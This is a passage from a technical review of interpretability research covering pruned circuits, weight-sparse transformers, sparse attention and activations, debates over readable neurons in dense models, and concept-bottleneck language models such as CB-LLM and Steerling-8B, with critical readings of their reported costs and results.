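Without retraining, the reasoning models tested so far start to lose substantial accuracy when somewhere between 40% and 70% of their weights are zeroed. The Boolean circuits' ratio of over 99.96% isn't comparable, since it counts connections instead of weights, and the circuits cover a single task and fill the gaps with values from the full model. A closer comparison is the fine-tuned BERT that Kurtic and colleagues compressed tenfold with less than 1% accuracy loss. They also zeroed weights for a single task, but BERT is much smaller and was retrained.

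### When a simplified model meets new data

A simplified model that matches the original on a test set may still behave differently elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They simplified the vectors that determine which positions an attention module attends to, rather than using masks. They either kept only a few directions or replaced each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones. In another version, each position could attend to only one other position.

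In the first task, the model had to close nested brackets of 20 types in the right order. With 4 of the 32 directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data, but it often disagreed with the original on new patterns, where the original was still nearly perfect. Someone studying the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises. With attention restricted to one position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. Someone studying that version would have missed some of the original's failures.

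The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java and tested on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention module) at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, among cases the original model got right. Predictions consistently stayed the same more often on Java than on the other languages. The gap was largest for a head that helps copy words from earlier in the code. With that head simplified, predictions for repeated words stayed the same 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% of the time on the other languages.

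The gap did not appear for Java code with deeper nesting, or for a task that used a familiar command in new combinations. The models were also tiny by current standards. But Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, and they suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

Later work that included bigger models found circuits that did much worse on other versions of their task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several versions of four standard tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They found a circuit for each version in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it on the other versions. Only 43 of 136 pairs of circuits worked on each other's versions. One Qwen circuit for identifying the contents of the first box in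 a list recovered 93% of the full model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, but only 27% when the question was about the eighth box.

A circuit can also look good because it combines several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions, the search returned one circuit that worked well on both, although the circuits found separately for each task failed on the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the reverse, where two circuits with few connections in common both preserve performance on the same task. Such circuits may still behave differently on prompts outside that task.

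A claim that pruning preserved accuracy therefore applies only to data like the test set. For example, the CodeLlama instruction circuit is 2.75 points less accurate than the full model on instruction prompts, but 14.75 points less accurate on few-shot prompts, where the same kind of Boolean expression follows three solved examples.

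## Training language models with most weights at zero

The Boolean circuits in CodeLlama were hard to interpret even with more than 99.96% of the model's connections removed, because nothing in its training had encouraged simple computation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI encourage it from the start by holding most weights at zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Their models have much smaller circuits than dense models with the same pretraining loss, but need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Other researchers have since looked for kinds of sparsity that require less compute, and some now argue that the neurons of ordinary models are already readable enough.

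### Keeping only the largest weights

Training starts with a dense transformer. After every optimiser step, the method keeps a fixed number of weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix of four weights may keep two, and a step leaves it with 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6, it becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.6. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so one of them can become nonzero again if a later step makes it larger than one of the kept weights. The network can therefore move a computation onto its remaining connections, which a model pruned after training can't do.

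The number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The limit also applies to the vectors that represent tokens, but not to a table of which token tends to follow which. That table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. A milder limit allows at most a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at each point in the network.

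Most of the models have 8 layers and vectors with 2,048 entries. A standard transformer of that shape has about 400 million weights in its layers, so keeping 1 in 1,000 would leave about 400,000. The models were trained only on Python code written by versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. The results don't cover ordinary prose or long chains of reasoning.

The interpretability score, also used in the first section, is the geometric mean size of the smallest circuits that reach a task loss of 0.15 on 20 Python tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. The geometric mean keeps one large circuit from dominating the score. For example, circuits with 10, 10 and 1,000 connections have a geometric mean of 46 and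 an ordinary mean of 340.

### The circuit that closes a string

The line `print("hello")` must close with a double quotation mark because it opened with one. The model reads the opening bracket and quotation mark as a single token, and the circuit works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to that token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
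2. A later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match best. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the type supplies the value. The last position therefore receives a positive number after a double mark and a negative number after a single one, and the model closes the string to match.

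The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one entry that a module reads from the running vector or writes to it. The two neurons and two attention channels at the circuit's core have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those 9. In a dense model with vectors of 2,048 entries, the same four components would have about 16,000. Because the sparse circuit has so few connections, Gao and colleagues think someone could understand it by following them, without first choosing a task.

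Their explanation treats the head's query as a constant. Fixing the query at one value for all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026, while zeroing the head's output raised it by 0.000147, so the simplification is good but not exact. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far, treating a high average as a sign that the list is nested. The average shrinks as the text grows. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while two among 40 give 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full sparse model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence that the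 researchers understand the model than the circuit's small size is, because it concerns inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

The bracket circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its six channels have 283 connections, and the simplified description leaves out 59 other units with another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those seemed simple, so the other 17 may be worse.

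### The trade-off between capability and circuit size

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models of similar pretraining loss stays much the same when the task-loss target is made stricter or looser. Removing a circuit from the full sparse model badly damages the model's performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

Sparsity reduces capability when the size of the model stays fixed. Gao and colleagues plot pretraining loss against circuit size for models of several widths. At any one width, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights reduces both. One would expect the lower loss, since a wider model can compute whatever the narrow one does by leaving its extra units unused. The circuits shrink partly because the same number of weights is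 spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections.

How much accuracy a model loses through weight sparsity depends on the dense model it is compared with. A sparse model is less accurate than a dense model of equal width but matches a small enough dense model. Longer training lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger, so it doesn't remove the trade-off between loss and circuit size. Widening the models has limits too. Gao and colleagues report that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

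### Why sparse models are expensive

A model with 400,000 nonzero weights needs few multiplications in principle, but current chips benefit little from zeros in irregular places. The fastest parts of a graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these parts perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also requires gradients and running averages for the zeroed weights, to determine which should become nonzero again. In practice, a sparse model takes about as much computation to train as a dense model of the same width but performs like a much smaller dense model.

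Better software could narrow the gap. Gao and colleagues found that when fewer than 1% of weights are nonzero, the slower parts of the chip become the better choice, but their training method could not yet take advantage of this. They expect sparse models to remain at some disadvantage even on purpose-built hardware, because it would have to route every weight separately. They conclude that nobody will be able to train frontier models this way. They also aim to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, released in 2020. If the ratio stayed the same, the largest would need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model.

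The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, from the same project, calls having to train a new model "a terrible cost" of the approach, accepted because the circuits come out so clean.

### Bridges to dense models

So that findings about sparse models can also help explain dense ones, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model and connect the two with bridges. Before each attention and MLP module, one small network translates the dense model's internal vector into the sparse model's, and another translates back. The training loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other when their predictions differ from the dense model's.

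A researcher can then change one readable unit in the sparse model and translate that change into the dense model. In the first test, the dense model was given a string that opened with a double quotation mark. Gao and colleagues set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single mark and translated the difference into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end with a colon. The dense model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less strongly.

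Two successful edits in a four-layer model don't show that the sparse model explains the dense one, because a translated change could push the dense model towards the right token without using its usual mechanism. Tokens that are hard for a dense model also tend to be hard for a sparse one, and the correlation is about as high as between two dense models from different training runs. This is some further evidence that the two kinds of model work alike, although the same tokens can be hard for different reasons.

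Using bridges still requires training a separate sparse model for each dense model. Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception or refusals.

### Whether the circuits match the full model

A small circuit may perform a task differently from the full model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results and presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the sparse models' real computations.

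Gao and colleagues' method could find a circuit that performs a task differently from the full model. Cao and colleagues' control with random layers showed that choosing a mask is a form of learning. After pruning, Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuit's output to fit the task, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified. Showing that the task fails without the circuit doesn't rule out a difference, because a unit can be necessary in the full model but play a different role there than in the circuit.

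The researchers discuss a stricter standard, under which any two values of a unit that supposedly mean the same thing should be interchangeable, and a unit outside the circuit should be able to take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the task. They tested the first requirement by reducing each unit to two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. The second was much harder to meet than a test that freezes units at their averages. The 16-fold difference could hold despite these objections, since both models went through the same procedure. However, it measures how small a sufficient circuit can be, which may differ from how much of the full model a person has to understand.

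### Explaining single weights

Circuits depend on the choice of task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this by asking when each weight matters across general text. They tested weights from the MLP layers of four models: one of the Python models from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M, a small dense model trained on varied text. The procedure for each weight has three steps:

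1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in the text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".
3. Test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss to within 0.00004 of its original value, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the effect and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

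The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that have a passing rule. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

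(The abstract's range of 12% to 31% doesn't match any of these columns.)

Drori's two models provide the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and a dataset. Sparse training raised the strict rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The models were not matched on pretraining loss, however, so the comparison doesn't show how much sparse training would raise the rate at equal capability. Part of the difference may also come from the measurement. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one changes very little and the score is noisier. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ranking of models when they compared only weights with similar effects, but the dense models had few weights with large effects.

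Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no rule that passes the strict test. Some of these weights may have simple roles that the rules can't describe, because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't express conditions such as "inside an open string" or "about a person". The choice of language model changes the pass rates by up to about 30 points. About 99% of the sparse models' parameters are zeros, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's statement that most parameters have explanations if one counts the zeros is true but reveals little about the nonzero weights.

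A passing rule describes when a weight matters, but a reader still has to work out what the weight does. In the Python model, one neuron responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Their rules include separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, whereas someone who looked only at the neuron would have called it a digit detector.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) simplifies an already trained model by cutting the links through which attention moves information between tokens, rather than by zeroing weights. Each link gets a gate that is either open or closed, depending on the two tokens' vectors. Further training then minimises the number of open gates while keeping the pretraining loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates grows when the loss is under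 the limit and eases when it is over.

| Model | Original loss | Limit on loss | Links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits. According to the abstract, the models retain their original loss, but the limits allow perplexity to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. In return, the number of attention heads needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5, and the number of links between parts fell by a factor of 5 to 97. For the task of copying a sequence of letters, GPT-2's circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9.

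This method takes far less compute than weight-sparse training, and it works on a model more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues' typical ones. But it simplifies only the connections between tokens, leaving the MLPs and the weights inside the attention heads as dense as before. The texts were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so tasks that draw on distant parts of a long document could lose more accuracy.

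Another option is to limit how many neurons are active at once. Softmax linear units, an early design of this kind, made neurons compete so that strong ones suppressed weak ones. According to Barez and colleagues, the weak neurons still carried mixtures of concepts, and a later rescaling step could amplify them again. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, closed this loophole by setting all but the K most active neurons in each MLP to exactly zero. They trained 35 small models on children's stories and found that this formula fits the loss well:

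loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of MLP neurons for each entry in the model's vector. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider brings it back down.

Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 can fire for each token. They tested whether its neurons were readable by having a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on other texts. The judgements were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model of equal loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model as wide as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so width alone doesn't explain the gain.

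The dense model with equal loss has an eighth as many MLP neurons. This eightfold increase in one part of the network is much smaller than the factor of 100 to 1,000 that weight sparsity requires, though the models are tiny and the two approaches simplify different things. With few active neurons, a reader has less to examine for any one token. But each neuron still connects to every entry of the running vector, so the reasons it fired can be as complicated as in a dense model. Even so, Korznikov and colleagues found that a median of 12 neurons reproduced a single prediction, such as "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something. Those circuits each cover one prompt, while Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task.

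### Neurons in ordinary models

The case for accepting these accuracy losses depends on dense models being too tangled to read directly. One sign of tangling is polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers have misread this evidence. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on design flaws in older networks and on weak tools, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

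In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a technical paper on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons for every token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single main role. Using an AI agent's description of a neuron, a judge could tell texts that activate it from random texts 95% of the time, although random texts are easy to rule out. In a harder test, replacing a removed neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the restorable damage.

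A different set of neurons is inactive for each token, so the model still needs all of its weights and the 92.2% isn't a pruning ratio. A small rise in loss can also accompany a bigger drop in reasoning performance, as it did when Jang and colleagues pruned a smaller Qwen model.

In another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous group tested how far the result extends by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% (inneratom-ai, 2026). In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, about 14,000, and the largest needed 21.5%, about 286,000. Even a reader who understood every neuron would therefore have many to follow for each token. The group also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active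 expert untouched. With that expert counted, the Qwen model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached conclusions closer to Goodfire's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which look unrelated, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

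In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The models were trained without restrictions, so they lost no accuracy.

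If these findings hold widely, nobody needs to train a sparse model just to get units that people can describe. The findings would also be consistent with dense models' poor scores in the earlier tests. Korznikov and colleagues took their dense neurons from tiny networks and used a much weaker describer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights, and a neuron can respond to one clear concept even if none of its thousands of input weights has a clear role on its own.

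A description of when a neuron fires doesn't explain how the network computed it, and in a dense model that explanation involves thousands of small connections. This is the best remaining argument for sparse weights. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron, but they had no weight-sparse model to compare with. Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models and counted individual neurons as units in both, so readable neurons don't automatically make circuits small. Their dense models were small and knew only Python, though, and the gap in circuit size could be narrower in a large modern model. Testing this would require measuring circuits in such a model and in a sparse one of equal loss, with the same tasks and the same rule for replacing removed parts. The result would still cover only models with public weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*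 (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on those labs' unpublished architectures.

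## Language models that generate text through concepts

A few developers have built language models that write text and pass their predictions through named concepts. The concept bottleneck models covered so far also use named concepts, but they mostly choose from a short list of answers. Weight-sparse models can write text, but their units have no names until someone works out what each one does.

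Generating text through concepts is much harder than classifying news stories. Suppose a model's only concepts are the four AG News topics, and each is represented by a unit that is either 0 or 1. The output layer then gets the same input at every position of every sports story, so the model must predict the same next word after "The striker scored a" as after "The match took place in". Continuous values would let the predictions vary somewhat, but four numbers are still far too few to choose well among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary.

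Developers therefore add a side channel of unnamed units, which lets the model write fluently. But the side channel can carry everything the output layer needs, so training may leave the concept units with hardly any influence on the text.

### Removing the topic from the side channel

Sun and colleagues addressed this problem with a generative version of CB-LLM, built on Llama-3-8B. The transformer's vector goes to a concept layer and a side channel in parallel, and a linear layer uses both outputs to score every token. The concepts are the class labels of the four datasets they had used for classification, such as world, sport, business and technology for AG News.

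To keep the topic out of the side channel, they train it against an opponent:

1. A linear classifier learns to predict the topic from the side channel's output.
2. The side channel learns to make the classifier's probabilities as even as possible, which means 25% for each topic on AG News.
3. Meanwhile, the concept units learn to predict the topic, and the whole network learns to predict the next token.

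Training minimizes the sum of all these losses and a penalty on the weights that connect concepts to tokens. The classifier has no role after training.

Removing topic information from the side channel conflicts with predicting words. To continue "The striker scored a", the side channel should favour "goal", but doing so also reveals that the story is about sport. It is therefore hard to remove all the topic information without losing some fluency.

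Sun and colleagues tested whether the concept units could steer the model. They set one unit to 100 and the others to zero, had the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a RoBERTa classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The table shows the percentage that did. The last row shows the expected score for a model that ignored the units and wrote about each class equally often.

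| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial loss | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Without adversarial loss | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7 |

The adversarial loss makes a large difference to steering. Sun and colleagues describe steering without it as close to random. That fits the SST2 result, but the score is about twice chance on AG News and three times chance on DBpedia, so the concept units had some influence even without the adversarial loss. Setting a unit to 100 is a strong intervention, so the test doesn't measure how much the units contribute to ordinary text.

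The units recognise topics almost as accurately as a Llama-3-8B classifier, scoring 0.5 points lower on SST2 and AG News and almost the same on the other two datasets. In a chatbot with four concept units, two detected whether a request was harmful with 99.96% accuracy, and the other two steered the reply towards a harmless or a toxic answer with 91% success.

### What the perplexity scores measure

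To check the quality of the writing, Sun and colleagues had an ordinary pretrained Llama-3-8B score the generated texts. These are the perplexities, where lower is better:

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B (baseline) | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| CB-LLM without adversarial loss | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |

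CB-LLM's perplexity is 37% higher than the baseline's on SST2, 46% higher on AG News and 97% higher on Yelp, but 9% lower on DBpedia. On Yelp, where the perplexities are about 13 and 6.6, the scoring model assigned CB-LLM's tokens about half the probability, on average, that it assigned the baseline's. Sun and colleagues call the perplexities similar and conclude that generation quality does not suffer. They argue that small differences don't matter because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can quickly rise to around 500. That is a good reason to think that text with a perplexity of 13 is readable, but not that 13 is similar to 6.6.

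On Yelp and AG News, most of the increase in perplexity appears even without the adversarial loss, so it must come from the new layers or their training. On SST2, the adversarial loss doubles the perplexity, but the version without it scores better than the baseline, which suggests the measure is unreliable there.

A low perplexity also doesn't guarantee good writing, since a model that kept repeating "The food was great" would score very well. The test doesn't measure how well CB-LLM predicts text that people wrote, or whether it has kept Llama's knowledge and reasoning. Comparing the two models' losses on the same unseen texts would give a better estimate of how much the concept layer reduces accuracy.

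### How Steerling-8B makes a prediction

Steerling-8B uses far more concepts and was trained with them from the start. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, released its weights in February 2026. The company's researchers describe the design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Steerling has about 8 billion weights and is a diffusion model, so it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps instead of writing strictly from left to right.

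After the last transformer layer, a concept module splits the vector h at each position into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

For the known part, the module gives each of 33,732 named concepts an activation between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results. The unknown part works the same way, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how the developers try to identify these concepts after training by looking at which tokens their vectors favour. The residual is what remains of h. In the final model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones contribute at each position.

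The output layer is linear, so every token's score splits into the same three parts. The token "goal" might get 1.5 from known concepts such as football, 3.5 from unknown concepts and 1.0 from the residual, for a total of 6.0.

The three parts of this breakdown always sum to h, whatever the concepts mean, because the residual is defined as h minus the other two. So unless someone intervenes, the finished model's output layer receives the same vector it would if the module were removed. The module can therefore reduce performance only through its effects on training, such as the extra losses and the compute it uses.

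Both the unknown concepts and the residual are side channels, and Madsen and colleagues restrict them during training. They randomly drop part of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't rely on it completely. One loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones leave out. Another penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. Like the classifier in CB-LLM, this penalty detects only linear relationships.

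### Labels for a trillion tokens

The known concepts need labels for the whole training corpus, which is far too large for people to label. Madsen and colleagues had a Mistral language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing dog" and "missing pet incident", and discarded incoherent groups. They had the Mistral model name the remaining groups, then merged near-duplicates. Finally, they trained a smaller network to assign the resulting concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages.

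The labels are noisy, as a language model rated the assigned concepts 2.94 on average on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage). The names did better in a small human study. Annotators who saw only the words typical of a concept found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. They rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators.

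Each label covers a whole passage, so the model has to work out which tokens express the concept. The concept loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

passage score = 1 − product over tokens of (1 − activation).

Three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93, so one strongly active token is enough to match a positive label.

Early in training, the true labels replace the predicted activations, so that the output layer learns to use the concepts as labelled. The share of replacements falls to half during the main training run and to zero in mid-training, a shorter second stage.

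### The loss gap at equal compute

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models to measure what the module costs. Two families were ordinary left-to-right models and two were diffusion models, each with and without the module. For every compute budget, they trained several sizes, estimated the lowest loss the budget could achieve, and fitted a formula of the form

lowest loss = constant × compute^exponent.

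| | Exponent without module | Exponent with module |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right models | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion models | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The concept models' slopes in the table differ from the baselines' by more than their 90% confidence intervals. With each tenfold increase in compute, the concept models' loss falls relative to the baseline's by about 2% for left-to-right models and 4% for diffusion models. If a left-to-right concept model's loss were 5% higher than the baseline's at 10¹⁹ operations, it would be 2.6% higher at 10²⁰, and the concept model would overtake the baseline soon after 10²¹. Guide Labs nevertheless describes the result as "the same slope and a small constant gap" in its summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), and as a "fixed tax" in an earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*.

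(The 5% is invented. The paper plots the loss curves but prints no figure for the gap at equal compute, so its size can only be read off a graph.)

The narrowing is probably at least partly an artefact, as Madsen and colleagues point out. They used the same concept library for every model, so the module makes up 89% of the weights in the smallest model, compared with 4% in Steerling. This raises the loss of the small concept models and makes the improvement with scale look steeper. The evidence doesn't suggest that the gap grows with scale, but it doesn't establish that the gap is constant either.

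The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than Madsen and colleagues describe. They put it at three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, but their listed budgets span a factor of 17 for models without the module and 31 for models with it. The two ranges overlap only between 10¹⁹ and about 10²⁰ operations. Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 700 times the top of that overlap.

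No one trained an 8-billion-weight model without the module on the same data, so the loss gap at Steerling's size is unknown. Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling's loss of 2.72 was within 0.11 of a forecast from the smaller concept models. That is a test of the forecast, not of the cost, because both numbers concern models with concepts. (A difference of 0.11 in loss also means a perplexity about 12% higher than forecast.)

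The compute count includes running the concept module but not labelling the data. This omission is probably minor, because running the labelling network (0.6 billion weights) over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% to 3% of Steerling's training compute.

### Training without the residual

In one experiment, Madsen and colleagues tested a tighter bottleneck by training a model with 1.5 billion transformer weights without the residual, so that everything had to pass through the known and unknown concepts. Its loss was well above the standard version's throughout training. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four endings for a passage, accuracy dropped from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its accuracy above chance. They called the harm to capability large and kept the residual.

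Even this version could use about 100,000 unnamed concepts. A model limited to the named ones would presumably do worse, but the paper doesn't test one.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports instead that dropping the residual had only a small effect on several standard tests. Both results could be right. The announcement concerns a finished 8-billion-weight model that had been trained to work with part of its residual missing. The experiment was one of the small trials used to settle Steerling's design, and it removed the residual before training began. Standard tests can also miss damage that shows up in harder tasks, as the pruning experiments on maths problems showed.

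### Whether capability and interpretability improve together

Guide Labs presents the scaling results as evidence that capability and interpretability can improve together. Both can improve with scale even if concept models remain less accurate than ordinary models of the same size. For example, if scaling lowered the loss of ordinary models from 3.0 to 2.5 and that of concept models from 3.1 to 2.6, the concept models would become more capable, and perhaps easier to interpret, but their loss would still be 0.1 higher at both sizes.

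Madsen and colleagues measure interpretability in four ways: how well the module predicts the concept labels, how independent the known and unknown parts are, how much of each token's score comes from concepts, and how well a concept's name matches the tokens its vector makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* adds that scores are comparable across model sizes because every model uses the same fixed concept library. But an ordinary model has no concept module, so these measures can't be used to compare it with Steerling.

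All four measures improved with compute in the small models. Training directly minimises the concept loss and the correlation between the two parts, and it also pushes the residual towards zero, so improvement in those three is unsurprising. The improvement in the match between tokens and names is more interesting because the main training run doesn't optimise it, but the match seems to level off. An experimental model with 1.5 billion weights reached about 3.7 out of 5, while Steerling, with more than 200 times the compute, reached 3.77.

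In Steerling after mid-training, 88% of each token's score comes from concepts. This figure combines known (named) and unknown concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the score depends on the known ones. The calculation also ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers the score. If the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the calculated share for concepts is 90%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

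Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is also hard to interpret because it is averaged over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage has eight concepts, a model that gave every concept the same small probability in every passage would also score about 0.002. The AUC of 96.2% in the release announcement is better evidence that Steerling detects concepts. AUC is the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one.

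Steerling's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU peaked about halfway through training and then fell by roughly a quarter. The match between tokens and names peaked in the first third, and the known and unknown parts became more entangled in the final third. Madsen and colleagues blame most of this on a schedule that hid too many tokens late in training. Mid-training repaired much of the damage, but later instruction training raised the entanglement measure from 1.55 to 2.86.

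The entanglement forecast also depends on which formula is used. Madsen and colleagues highlight that Steerling's entanglement of 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone. Their other formula, which takes model size and data as separate inputs and fits the small models more closely, predicted 0.62.

### Comparisons with other models

Guide Labs had no matched baseline, so it compares Steerling with open models of similar size. The table shows each model's average accuracy on seven tests and its training compute relative to Steerling's.

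| Model | Compute | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

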